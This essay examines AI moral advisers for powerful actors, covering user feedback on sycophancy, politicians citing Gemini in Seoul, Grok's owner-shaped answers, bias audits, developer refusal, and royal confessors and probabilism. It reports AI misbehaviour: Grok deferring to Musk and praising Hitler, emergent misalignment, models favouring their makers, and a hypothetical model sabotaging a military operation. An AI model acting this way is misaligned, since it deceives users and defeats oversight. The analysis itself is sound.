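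In some of these conversations, users described a partner or relative, and the AI called that person "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship. It had usually heard only one side. Some users appear to have acted on these moral judgements. But the judgements were about someone else, and a person can ask for them every day without ever having their own conduct corrected. A president might use an AI this way to judge her rivals.

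Users gave a thumbs-up to the troubling conversations more often than to the average one, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found. Among conversations with user feedback, the moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but different people may have been giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more.

The researchers also think that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI which replaces a user's moral judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it is well-intentioned. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to leave a partner, but it works badly for a powerful actor whose values are the problem. An AI that helped a cruel ruler act on his deeply held principles would have empowered him in this sense. The researchers might answer that an AI can raise considerations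 without imposing a verdict, as the Socratic adviser does. That would still give the ruler something to think about, but he could avoid the conclusion more easily than if the AI stated it.

### "I asked Gemini"

In a public example from South Korea, the first chief of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung on 20 October 2026. Heads of investigative bodies had not usually attended such meetings. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers, so its chief should keep his distance from them.

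The next day Lee posted on X, under the heading "I asked Gemini", an answer from Google's AI system. According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, the answer was that keeping the agency's chief and the head of the Prosecution Service out of the cabinet would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority.

His opponents then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party said it had warned that attendance could make the investigators seem less independent. Yoon Sang-hyun, from the same party, told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. The party's leader said Gemini had told him that Lee's own criminal trials, suspended since he took office, should "of course" resume.

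Na Kyung-won, another opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Her colleague Park Soo-young claimed that Gemini is well known for giving people the answer they want if they press it, Segye Ilbo reported. Park was accusing Lee of having pressed it, but he may have been guessing. A politician from the smaller Reform Party suggested that the president had no aides left who were willing to criticise him.

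According to OhmyNews, Lee replied on 22 October that he had cited Gemini to make his critics feel how elementary their mistake was, not because he didn't know the answer. His spokesman said Lee had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

If we take Lee at his word, he had already made up his mind and asked only about the law, so he was not consulting an AI moral adviser. He then used the answer against his opponents. His critics did much the same. Everyone in the dispute published an answer that supported what they already thought, which looks like selective exposure. But we see only the answers that politicians chose to publish. Someone who asked Gemini and got an unwelcome answer would probably have kept quiet about it, and might have been persuaded. The episode shows how politicians use AI in public arguments but provides very little evidence about what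 they ask in private.

It also doesn't prove that Gemini agrees with whoever is asking. The answer Lee got was about whether the law puts these agencies under the president, while Kim's was about whether attendance might damage public confidence in them. Both answers could be correct, since a president can have the legal right to do something unwise. Yoon's answer is harder to reconcile with Lee's, but an action can be both "lawful" and "inappropriate". A politician can get confirming advice even from an AI that isn't sycophantic, by choosing a question whose honest answer suits him.

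This is a problem for Shulman's hope that a trusted public system would make it embarrassing for politicians to ignore good advice. Both sides in Seoul had access to the same system, and it did not settle their dispute. The result might have been different if they had first agreed on the question, such as whether the chief should attend, given both the law and the risk to public confidence. Neither side had much reason to propose this, since each already had an answer it liked.

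Evidence that Lee takes moral advice from an AI would have to come from a case where he asked it before making a decision. If he had done so and disliked the answer, he would have had little reason to post it.

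## Could the powerful commission AI advisers that share their values?

President Lee and his opponents questioned a system that Google had built for the general public, so each of them needed a question whose answer suited him. A powerful actor could instead order a bespoke model, an AI model that a developer trains or adapts to one client's specification. Such a model could give answers that suit the client whatever the question.

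Powerful actors can have respectable reasons to commission their own AI advisers. Shulman points out that if you ask ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and the answer favours OpenAI, you might doubt it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favour their makers. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own makers than about the other companies. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. One of the most slanted answers came from a DeepSeek model asked about OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. The answer was that the claim was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits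 over data.

A prime minister who has to regulate these companies could therefore reasonably want her own adviser. But anyone who can remove the maker's bias from a model can probably also make it share the client's bias.

### How a client can shape an adviser

The cheapest method is to write instructions, called a system prompt, which developers place before every conversation. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is probably the clearest example so far of an owner changing a model's opinions this way. In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Under the mid-May instructions, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy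 media". By early July xAI had instructed it to be "politically incorrect", and Grok answered that the left had been more violent.

Musk sometimes intervened over a single answer. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. But his control was limited. By 11 July Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions but left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

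A client can also choose what the adviser reads. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had been given new instructions to assume some media information was biased, and that Grok had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation while telling a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". If the housing minister's adviser read only the property developers' submissions, it would have very little information about her 4,000 tenants.

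Further training changes the model itself. The developer collects examples of the answers the client wants and adjusts the model until it gives similar ones without being instructed to. The examples could be the client's own words. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes moral advisers trained on what a person has written. These would infer the person's values as they shift and help the person reflect on who they want to be. For a ruler, the training material would include his speeches and decrees.

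Finally, a developer can write a statement of values and train the model to fit it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs, called Claude's Constitution and the Model Spec, but a ruler could keep such a statement secret.

A client who wants such an adviser doesn't have to build a model from scratch, which costs far more than adapting an existing one. Clients also have many suppliers to choose from. Finke and Casper counted 17 companies that ranked, at some point in the year to April 2026, among the nine most-used providers on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

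### What users and auditors can detect

Instructions are the easiest to check, because a model will sometimes recite them. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes subscribing to the new Grok 4 in July 2025 and asking it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". When Willison asked to see its instructions, Grok showed him a text that contained nothing about consulting Musk.

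Willison's best guess was that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. Four days later, xAI gave a similar explanation and added a line instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. The behaviour was also inconsistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison of both sides.

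So an adviser can defer to its owner even if nobody has told it to. Had Musk asked Grok 4 for its opinion that week, it might have looked up his posts and repeated his own view to him as if it were independent advice. The episode also shows that auditors can't rely on the instructions alone. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, prints a version of Grok 4's instructions that includes the phrase "Trust your own knowledge and values". Those values came from training, and auditors can't learn what they are by reading the instructions.

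Detecting the effects of training usually takes statistics. Finke and Casper used 25 question templates, which would give 108,150 answers to score if every model answered every story in every form. They rate each company's models on a scale from 0, meaning no favouritism towards the company, to 1, meaning total favouritism. xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper say this understates the bias, since no usable model could come near 1, and that users could not detect such favouritism through normal conversation.

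Suppose a rival suspects that the housing minister's AI adviser favors landlords. He tests it on disputes so finely balanced that a fair adviser would back the landlord half the time. If this one does so 65% of the time, ten disputes would produce only one or two extra answers for the landlord, which could easily be luck. He would need about 85 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard.

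To check an adviser for bias, an auditor would have to know what a fair adviser would say, and people disagree about that on moral questions. Finke and Casper avoided this problem by comparing each company's models with its competitors' models on the same stories. An auditor could compare a ruler's adviser with public models in the same way, but only with access to it. Willison got access to Grok by paying $22.50. But a head of state may be the only user of his private adviser, and he is unlikely to complain that it agrees with him.

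Even a ruler who wants an AI adviser that agrees with them has some reason to let outsiders inspect it, because someone could tamper with it. In May 2025 an xAI employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions. Grok repeated the warning in public, and xAI quickly disabled the instruction. If an aide made a similar change to a private adviser, the ruler might never find out.

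### Governments as customers

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A model must answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty, and be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

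Taken literally, the order would stop an agency from buying the president an adviser that treated his own party's programme as settled truth. But Trump presented it as protection from "woke Marxist lunacy", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what being free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) means in practice for a company. If the buyer decides what counts as a dogma, a neutrality rule gives the buyer considerable influence over the adviser's values. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, which might include advisers on whether to go to war.

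A government can also press a developer to drop its limits. In February 2026, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours about a reported dispute between the US government and Anthropic, in which Claude was unwilling to do much of what the government wanted in military and national security work. He thought developers had much less influence over models in this area than elsewhere, though perhaps still some.

In these cases, powerful people and governments tried to change what models say and do. Neither Musk nor the US government is known to have commissioned a private moral adviser, so the cases are better evidence that rulers could commission one that shares their values than that they want to.

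### Advisers that protect a doctrine

Shulman thinks there is very little demand for an AI that openly promises to lie to its user. Even the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means "truth". But he expects some people to buy an adviser that treats a doctrine as beyond question. These customers are already sure that their religion or politics is correct, and they notice that ordinary honest AI tends to weaken people's commitment to it. So they ask for an AI that will help them keep the values they consider good.

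An AI adviser built to uphold its customer's doctrine would need what Shulman calls "a contorted epistemology", an account of why it reasons differently about the doctrine than about whether code will run. Early on, it would have to get the customer to stop thinking about how someone had set it up. But AI would also make any doctrine easier to defend. Creationists are short of experts because very few scientists will argue that the Earth is young, whereas AI could write them any number of polished arguments.

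Wiblin doubts that many people would want this, because most people he knows would find it creepy to shut themselves off from anything that might change their minds. Shulman shares much of this optimism, and his best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding overall. But the answer here depends on whether the exceptions hold power, and some political systems select for them. He imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AIs undermine faith and others strengthen it. In his scenario, they quickly decide to have more of the second kind, use it themselves, and then compete to show who is most loyal.

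Commissioning AI that shares their values could affect who comes to power, as well as the advice rulers receive. Shulman notes that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking it terrible in many ways. If the party had used AI to maximise a measure of its members' loyalty, someone like him might have become a true believer on the way up, or never have been promoted.

### Does protecting a doctrine make the adviser worse at everything else?

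Shulman's hope that leaders will want accurate advisers depends on accuracy being useful to them. If protecting a doctrine also made an adviser give bad advice about budgets and elections, rulers might stop protecting the doctrine.

How much accuracy an adviser loses by adopting a ruler's doctrine should depend on the doctrine. Suppose a ruler has seized a province, holds that its inhabitants were delighted, and asks how many police to send there on the anniversary. An adviser that reasoned from this doctrine would recommend too few. To recommend the right number, it would have to assume that the inhabitants were not delighted, which it was supposed to deny. If the doctrine is instead that national glory matters more than what the inhabitants want, the adviser could forecast every riot without contradicting it, because the doctrine implies nothing about whether people will riot. The doctrines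 that most need moral correction may therefore be the ones an adviser can adopt with the least loss of accuracy.

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, points to the same conclusion. Queloz argues that truths about a subject like geography have to fit together and are the same for everyone. If Paris is west of Prague, anyone should believe it. He thinks truths about what to do are much less systematic. If he is right, an adviser that reasoned oddly about ethics would produce fewer obvious contradictions than one that reasoned oddly about geography.

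How far the damage spreads also matters. Suppose an ordinary adviser gets 90% of checkable questions right, and the doctrine affects 5% of the ruler's questions and halves accuracy on them. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to about 88%, and he would hardly notice. If the training lowered accuracy by ten points on all questions, he would get twice as many wrong answers as before, and his rivals would have better advice than he did.

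There is some evidence that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in other ways. MacAskill describes experiments on this effect, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code began to praise Hitler and talk of murdering humanity. One explanation is that bad behaviours tend to occur together in the human writing models learn from, so a model trained to do one bad thing takes on the character of someone who does others. MacAskill worries that a model trained to obey any order might likewise come to act like a psychopath, though he says only experiments can settle the question. Grok may have changed in a similar way without retraining. After xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

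Other evidence suggests that a bias needn't spread to the rest of a model's behaviour. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions, and its answers to the same 41 questions were much more neutral, so the instructions hadn't altered the underlying model. The models that were lenient towards their makers were also large companies' main products, and customers kept using them. Someone would presumably have noticed if favouring one company had ruined a model's coding or arithmetic. But Finke and Casper didn't measure competence, and they don't know whether the developers intended the bias.

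Technical failures may not deter rulers. The spillovers known so far were easy to spot, and came from training on plainly bad behaviour or from crude instructions. A patient developer could test for them and try again. Training that teaches a doctrine gently, along with good manners and plenty of sound advice on other subjects, might do little damage to the adviser's other behaviour.

### Should developers refuse?

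Developers could decline to build such advisers, and the best case for declining comes from MacAskill and Davidson's *The importance of AI character* (2026). By character they mean an AI's stable dispositions in ethically significant situations, including any that come from its instructions and filters. They imagine AIs as the closest confidants of leaders like Churchill, or Gorbachev when he refused to hold the Soviet Union together by force. These AIs could push back against reckless ideas and encourage leaders to think carefully about their values. A developer that accepted this argument would have a strong reason not to sell a version with those habits trained out.

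They also think public expectations are still forming. People could come to criticise companies that let clients train ethical limits away, or come to see the practice as normal. Either attitude might last, so a company's refusal now could have effects beyond the one client it turns away.

MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge the main weakness, which is that someone determined to seize power will typically ignore an AI's objections or tell it to behave differently, and many users can get around its character by changing its instructions or retraining it. If one company refuses a client, the client can also go to another. Shulman would deny North Korea access to powerful models for propaganda, but he says the problem is harder if very advanced models are openly released, because every dictatorship could then have them.

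How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag were a year, a refused ruler would get his adviser a year later. Even that delay could matter if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development, because the most important decisions might be made within that year.

Refusal would work best if only one company led the field, which MacAskill and Davidson think might be the case at the crucial time. But that is also when a company's control over the moral views of a head of government's adviser would be most alarming. MacAskill agrees with Wiblin that, even at the leading companies, only a few people are primarily responsible for their models' personalities. He wants AIs to have broad, uncontroversial concerns for other people and to help users think, rather than announce that Kant was right about ethics. Rulers may dispute even those concerns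 when they conflict with what the rulers want to do.

Publishing a model's values helps somewhat, since outsiders can then object to them and hold the company to them. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts, and Anthropic's constitution says that Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests. Models from both companies were still more lenient towards their makers, so publication doesn't guarantee compliance.

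MacAskill and Davidson describe how a government might react to an AI that follows its own conscience. In their example, an exemplary model judges a military operation unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon and switches to a competitor whose model follows instructions. MacAskill and Davidson suggest "compromise alignment", in which developers work out in advance what a broad coalition of those with hard power would accept, and secure its agreement. This might well prevent a confrontation, but it would also let the people who most need moral correction help decide what their AI advisers may say.

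A narrower refusal would take less power from the client. A bishop can reasonably want an adviser that reasons within Catholic teaching, and a developer that refused to build one would be imposing its own views. The developer could build it on the condition that it says so whenever a conclusion depends on a premise it may not question. A ruler could have an adviser on the same terms. He might never ask what it would conclude without the premise, but he would find it harder to forget that somebody had put the premise there. Shulman expects advisers that protect a doctrine to depend on their users forgetting this.

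### Against personal advisers

Some philosophers object to tailoring a moral adviser to its user, however honestly it is done. Queloz argues that because moral truths are less systematic, people have to do more of their practical deliberation for themselves. Leuenberger, in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025), prefers generalist advisers, although this need for individual deliberation might seem to favour tailored ones. Queloz takes up her line of thought in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), but argues that generalist advisers have fundamental limitations too.

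The need to deliberate for oneself might count against using a personal adviser. If the housing minister has to decide for herself what she owes the tenants, an adviser that has already predicted her conclusion from her old speeches leaves her little to work out. A generalist adviser would give her considerations that her speeches never mentioned.

A leader might accept a reminder of her own words more readily than a lecture from a stranger. A personal adviser trained on her speeches could point out, for example, that she once promised that nobody would lose a home without compensation. But this works only on people whose past words are better than their present plans. If a tyrant has said the same cruel things for thirty years, his adviser would find no inconsistency to raise with him.

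*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) adds the political objection that personalised advisers risk making domination more stable, because they turn social injustices into challenges of personal improvement. For example, an evicted tenant might get excellent advice on becoming more resilient. Among other constraints, the article proposes that people must be able to publicly contest the norms these advisers follow.

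A private adviser to a ruler would fail that test, since nobody else could see its norms. If he used the same model as his citizens, with the same instructions, he could still ignore it. But he couldn't quietly have its values changed to suit him, because millions of other people would get the changed answers too.

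## What European monarchs did with royal confessors and court chaplains

For several centuries Catholic kings employed royal confessors, priests whose duties included telling them when they had sinned. The confessor heard the king confess his sins, questioned him about them and decided whether to absolve him, which meant declaring in God's name that he was forgiven. Few historical advisers resemble an AI moral adviser as closely, because the king was asking what was right, not only how to get what he wanted.

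### What a confessor could ask

Nicole Reinhardt's *Voices of Conscience* (2016) is a history of the forty or so men who heard the confessions of the kings of Spain and France in the century and a half after 1600. In a review, Dewald (2017) explains that kings, like all Catholics, had to admit their sins, accept criticism and repent. But a king could choose his own priest and, to some extent, decide what the priest asked about.

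The two monarchies drew that limit in different places. According to another reviewer, Forrestal (2018), Spanish confessors sat on the council of state and on many *juntas*, panels that advised the king on a single issue. They gave advice on wars, taxes and even the currency. French kings claimed a nearly priestly standing, because bishops anointed them with holy oil at their coronations and their touch supposedly cured scrofula, a disease of the neck glands. They therefore insisted that their confessors keep to personal sins, such as adultery, and stay out of matters such as war. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, whose *Duties of a Christian Prince* appeared in 1619, thought a confessor should attend above all to the king's public sins.

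A believing king had strong reasons to want absolution. The Church taught that anyone who died in mortal sin without repenting would go to hell, and forgiveness ordinarily came through a priest. Without absolution he could not take communion, and the whole court would notice his absence at Easter. In France he also could not perform the ceremony of touching the sick to heal them. Louis XV, who would not give up his mistresses, stopped performing it in 1739.

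A king could always look for a more lenient priest or bully the one he had. But the Church taught that absolution did nothing for a person who was not sorry, so a king who believed this gained little from either.

The Jesuits, a Catholic order founded in 1540, supplied many of these priests. When King John III of Portugal asked for a confessor in 1552, the two Jesuits available were reluctant, but Ignatius of Loyola, the order's founder, ordered one of them to accept. He argued that spiritual help to rulers was worth more than help to other people, because all of a ruler's subjects benefited from it. The same reasoning applies to caring most about the moral views of powerful actors today.

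### The bishop who made an emperor repent

Churchmen who wanted confessors to stand up to kings had a famous precedent in Ambrose, the bishop of Milan. In 390, after a crowd in Thessalonica killed the commander of the local garrison, the emperor Theodosius had his soldiers massacre the townspeople. Ambrose wrote privately to Theodosius, who was living in Milan, and urged him to repent as King David had. He said he could not celebrate the Eucharist if the emperor attended. Theodosius put aside his imperial dress, did penance before the congregation and took communion again at Christmas. The better-known story that Ambrose stopped him in person at the church door is probably a legend.

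Theodosius seems to have heeded Ambrose, since he publicly admitted a terrible wrong. His motives are harder to judge. The historian Neil McLynn has argued that the penance also suited him because it turned a massacre into a display of Christian humility. Ambrose had an advantage over most royal confessors because Theodosius had not appointed him, could not easily remove him, and could not quietly have replaced him with another priest in the city.

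Ambrose had used the same power two years earlier for a much worse purpose. A Christian mob had burned down a synagogue in Callinicum, on the Euphrates, and Theodosius ordered the local bishop to pay for rebuilding it. Ambrose confronted him in church and refused to continue the service until he withdrew the order. Theodosius gave way, although his original order had been right.

### Theologians and the laws for the Americas

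On larger questions of policy, Spanish kings often consulted several theologians at once. They presented the policy as a case of conscience, such as whether the king could impose a certain tax without sin. The theologians gave their opinions, often in writing, and the king decided.

The New Laws of 1542 are the best case for this practice. Under the *encomienda* system, the Spanish crown granted colonists in the Americas the labour or tribute of indigenous communities. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once held such a grant, told the court of Charles V how colonists were treating indigenous people. Charles called a special panel to consider reform and then signed laws that banned further enslavement and stopped new grants. Existing grants would end when their holders died.

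Charles had political as well as moral reasons for the laws. The colonists were becoming a hereditary nobility an ocean away, and the laws would have limited their power. But reform was dangerous. In Peru, Gonzalo Pizarro led a revolt whose forces killed the viceroy in 1546. In Mexico, the official Charles sent to enforce the laws suspended the most unpopular parts. In October 1545 Charles repealed the rule that grants ended with their holders, though he kept the ban on enslavement.

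Charles sought moral advice and changed the law at some sacrifice, then reversed part of the change because the people who had to obey it revolted. Nobody had to persuade him that the friars were wrong. A ruler whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials would have less to fear from such a revolt, and might find it easier to keep such a reform.

Charles V kept seeking moral advice. In 1550 he ordered a halt to new conquests while another panel, in Valladolid, heard Las Casas debate the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who defended wars of conquest. The judges seem never to have issued a joint verdict.

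Theological advice could also push a king towards cruelty. When Philip III was considering expelling the Moriscos, Spaniards descended from Muslims, the churchman Juan de Ribera told him he was "obliged in conscience" to act swiftly, according to Sandberg's review of *Voices of Conscience*. In 1609 Philip began expelling about 300,000 of them.

### The rules of 1602

Jesuit leaders worried about what court life would do to their order. In 1593–94 a general congregation, the order's highest assembly, forbade members to meddle in princes' affairs of state. In 1602 the order's head, Claudio Acquaviva, issued an *Instruction for Confessors of Princes*, which another congregation ratified in 1608. Under it, a confessor was to avoid even the appearance of political power, to deal only with matters touching the prince's conscience, and normally to live in a Jesuit house.

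Bireley (2002), in *The Jesuits and Politics in Time of War*, calls the key passage ambiguous, because a war or a tax is both a political matter and a matter of conscience. In 1615 a Jesuit congregation gave treaties, successions to thrones and wars as examples of forbidden subjects, but it banned only public consultations about them, which seemed to leave a confessor free to advise in private. Muzio Vitelleschi, who led the Jesuits from 1615 to 1645, allowed more. He told a preacher at the Spanish court that a Jesuit was obliged to intervene in politics when the faith was at stake, and he let a Bavarian confessor attend council meetings if he kept silent and didn't vote.

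A scandal in Naples may have prompted the rules. Reinhardt (2017), in *Hernando de Mendoça (1562–1617), General Acquaviva, and the Controversy over Confession, Counsel*, describes how Mendoça, a Spanish Jesuit, became confessor to the viceroy and his wife. Other Jesuits accused him of being greedy, wearing silk slippers and going out at night. When Acquaviva sent an investigator, the viceroy's wife refused to receive him and threatened to withdraw her protection from the order. She and Mendoça then obtained privileges from the pope that freed Mendoça from his superiors' supervision.

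It is hard to say who was in the right. Mendoça also published a serious attack on favouritism and the sale of public offices in Naples, and Reinhardt suggests this may have been what angered the local elite. But Acquaviva learned from the affair that a confessor with a devoted patron could ignore the order that had trained him. Acquaviva's draft rules said a confessor should direct the prince's affection to the order, not to himself. AI companies could face a similar problem if a ruler became so attached to an AI adviser that he wouldn't let them inspect or correct it.

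### Lamormaini and the Edict of Restitution

*The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War* (Bireley 2003) compares Jesuit confessors at four Catholic courts during that war (1618 to 1648). William Lamormaini became confessor to the Holy Roman emperor Ferdinand II in 1624, when the two were already friends. His is the case that should most worry anyone who simply wants rulers to listen. In March 1624, Ferdinand had vowed to do whatever circumstances allowed for the good of the Catholic religion.

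By early 1628 Catholic armies controlled large parts of central and northern Germany. In March 1629 Ferdinand issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to return all the Church lands they had taken since 1555. His confessor, Lamormaini, saw the victories as a sign that God wanted Catholics to recover the land, and believed that refusing would in effect be a sin. He also planned to use the recovered property to pay for new Jesuit colleges.

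Ferdinand's first minister, Johann Ulrich von Eggenberg, and other moderates wanted to offer the Protestants concessions and secure what the Catholics had already won. They also argued on theological grounds that God had told the Hebrews to fight and promised to help them, but had made no such promise to the Catholics of Germany. The emperor and the Catholic princes still refused to compromise when they met at Regensburg in 1630, although King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden landed in northern Germany that summer. In 1631 Saxony and Brandenburg, the two main Protestant states that had stayed loyal to the emperor, joined the Swedes, largely because of the edict. The Swedes then crushed the Catholic army at Breitenfeld and later occupied Munich for a time.

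It is unclear how much of this was Lamormaini's doing. Maximilian of Bavaria later blamed the Jesuit militants for the failure to compromise at Regensburg, but he himself had refused to compromise, so he had a motive to blame others. Johannes Gans, confessor to the next emperor, said in 1641 that the edict was the main cause of the empire's troubles and that a few zealous but politically inexperienced advisers had shaped it. A Jesuit theologian, Laurentius Forer, complained that princes' councillors often blamed confessors for ideas the confessors had never had.

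Ferdinand also wanted the kind of advice he got. In a review of Bireley's *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War*, Braun notes that Lamormaini had so much influence only because Ferdinand wished it, and that Ferdinand's son did not let his own confessors play such a role. Lamormaini probably did more to make Ferdinand inflexible than to shape his aims. If Ferdinand would otherwise have accepted Eggenberg's safer compromise, then he heeded his confessor, with great harm to himself and others. If he would have rejected it anyway, Lamormaini mostly confirmed his views in religious language.

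Lamormaini may also have narrowed the advice that reached the emperor. In 1632 Vitelleschi passed on complaints that when Ferdinand asked Lamormaini to collect other Jesuits' opinions, Lamormaini tried to persuade them to agree with him and to stop those who still disagreed from telling the emperor. Vitelleschi did not necessarily believe this, and he kept supporting Lamormaini. But an adviser who summarises everyone else's advice could do great damage in this way, and a leader might well give an AI system that job.

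Ferdinand eventually got a second opinion. In February 1635, before making a peace that gave up much of the edict, he called 24 theologians to Vienna to tell him whether he could sign the peace in good conscience. Lamormaini spoke more than anyone else, but the great majority, including two of his fellow Jesuits, disagreed with him, and Ferdinand signed. The majority rejected Lamormaini's argument from providence, and many thought that theologians should set out the moral principles and leave lay councillors to apply them.

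Ferdinand's consultation was real, since his old friend was there to argue the other side. But years of fighting had made peace much more attractive. The theologians permitted what he already had reason to do, and we can't know whether he would have obeyed them if they had told him to fight on.

### Caussin and Richelieu

In France, Louis XIII's chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, tried to control the king's confessors. Jean Suffren, the king's confessor until 1631, often reported to Richelieu on the king's changing moods. Nicolas Caussin became confessor in March 1637. Richelieu chose him because he had written *The Holy Court*, a popular book on how to live a full Christian life among courtiers, but soon regretted the choice.

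Caussin came to believe that Cardinal Richelieu's policies were obstructing peace in Europe and heavily burdening the French people, especially the poor. He told the king so and tried to get Richelieu removed. By December Caussin was out of office and on his way to exile in Brittany. He stayed there until both Richelieu and the king had died, in 1642 and 1643.

According to New Advent, an online Catholic encyclopedia, Richelieu accused Caussin of putting false scruples in the king's mind and of disloyal dealings with another royal chaplain. The encyclopedia rejects a rival story that the quarrel was over whether a sinner who is sorry only out of fear has repented enough. Whatever the pretext, there's little doubt that Caussin lost his post because he had turned his moral advice against the king's chief minister. Louis had listened to him for months, and Richelieu most wanted him gone, so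 even when a leader is open to moral advice, subordinates may try to remove the adviser.

No Jesuit publicly defended Caussin. The order had been banned from most of France from 1594 to 1603, and it relied on the king and Richelieu to prevent a second expulsion. Bireley found no criticism of Richelieu in any of Vitelleschi's letters.

Rulers could also pressure the Jesuits over advice given at another court. In 1631 the Spanish chief minister, Olivares, angry that Lamormaini had obstructed Spanish policy in Vienna, summoned seven leading Spanish Jesuits. He threatened to bring their order under closer royal control and reminded them that 24 of its provinces lay in Spanish territory. He didn't carry out the threat, but Lamormaini had to write to him and to the Spanish king to explain himself. If a company sold AI advisers to several governments, one government could complain to it about the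 advice another had received.

### Louis XV at Metz

In August 1744 Louis XV fell dangerously ill at Metz while with his army. His mistress, the Duchess of Châteauroux, was with him. François de Fitz-James, bishop of Soissons and the king's first chaplain, would not give him the last sacraments until she had left. The king sent her away and asked pardon before witnesses for the scandal he had caused.

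The king recovered, and by November he had called back the duchess, who died within weeks, and ordered Fitz-James to stay in his diocese. The king's Jesuit confessor, who had been less forceful, kept his post.

Louis XV probably believed in hell throughout, but the threat of damnation had little effect on what he did while it seemed far off. When he thought he was dying, he had no time to find another priest or put off repentance. Once he was well, he could do both, and he lived for most of the next thirty years without the sacraments. In 1774, dying of smallpox, he sent away another mistress, Madame du Barry, and confessed.

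The reversal also suggests that he had never changed his mind about what he wanted. He did heed his chaplain for a few weeks, giving up something he valued. But he did so out of fear of punishment rather than a desire to do whatever was right, and he went back on the concession once the fear passed.

### How a lenient adviser became respectable

A king who chose an easy-going confessor took a risk, because an absolution he had no right to might be worthless. Probabilism offered him a way around this risk. The doctrine, which the Dominican theologian Bartolomé de Medina stated in 1577, held that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. An opinion counted as "probable" if it was defensible, either because good arguments supported it or because respected theologians held it, even if it was not more likely than not to be true.

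Suppose a king wants to seize a neighbour's province. Seventeen of the twenty best theologians think the war would be unjust, and he suspects they're right, but the other three defend it with serious arguments. A generous version of probabilism permits him to follow the three, so choosing an adviser who holds the more convenient view no longer looks like weakness.

The more theologians a king consulted, the more likely he was to find one who approved of his war. If each respected theologian had a 10% chance of approving an unjust war, independently of the others, a king who asked five would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one who approved, and a king who asked twenty would have about an 88% chance. Real theologians influenced one another, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with each theologian he asked. Forrestal reports that the growth of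 war, together with probabilism, led Catholic moralists to accept more causes for war as just.

Blaise Pascal, the mathematician, attacked the doctrine in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57. He wrote them to defend the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement in conflict with the Jesuits. In the early letters, a cheerful Jesuit explains to the narrator that a single serious theologian can make an opinion probable, and that a confessor must absolve a penitent who has acted on such an opinion, even if the confessor disagrees with it. Pascal argued that this let people choose whichever rule suited them and left the priest unable to object. He addressed the last two letters to François Annat, confessor to Louis XIV.

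*Moral Theology, Culture of Counsel, and the Society of Jesus* shows that many critics worried that probabilism would encourage political counsellors to defer to rulers' whims.

The defenders replied that Pascal had quoted Jesuit writers selectively and made rare, lax opinions look like the teaching of the whole order. They also defended the doctrine itself, arguing that a genuinely doubtful law does not bind, and that where learned people disagree, a priest has no right to impose his own severity on a penitent as if it were God's command. Requiring everyone to take the strictest view in every doubtful case, they said, would make ordinary life nearly impossible.

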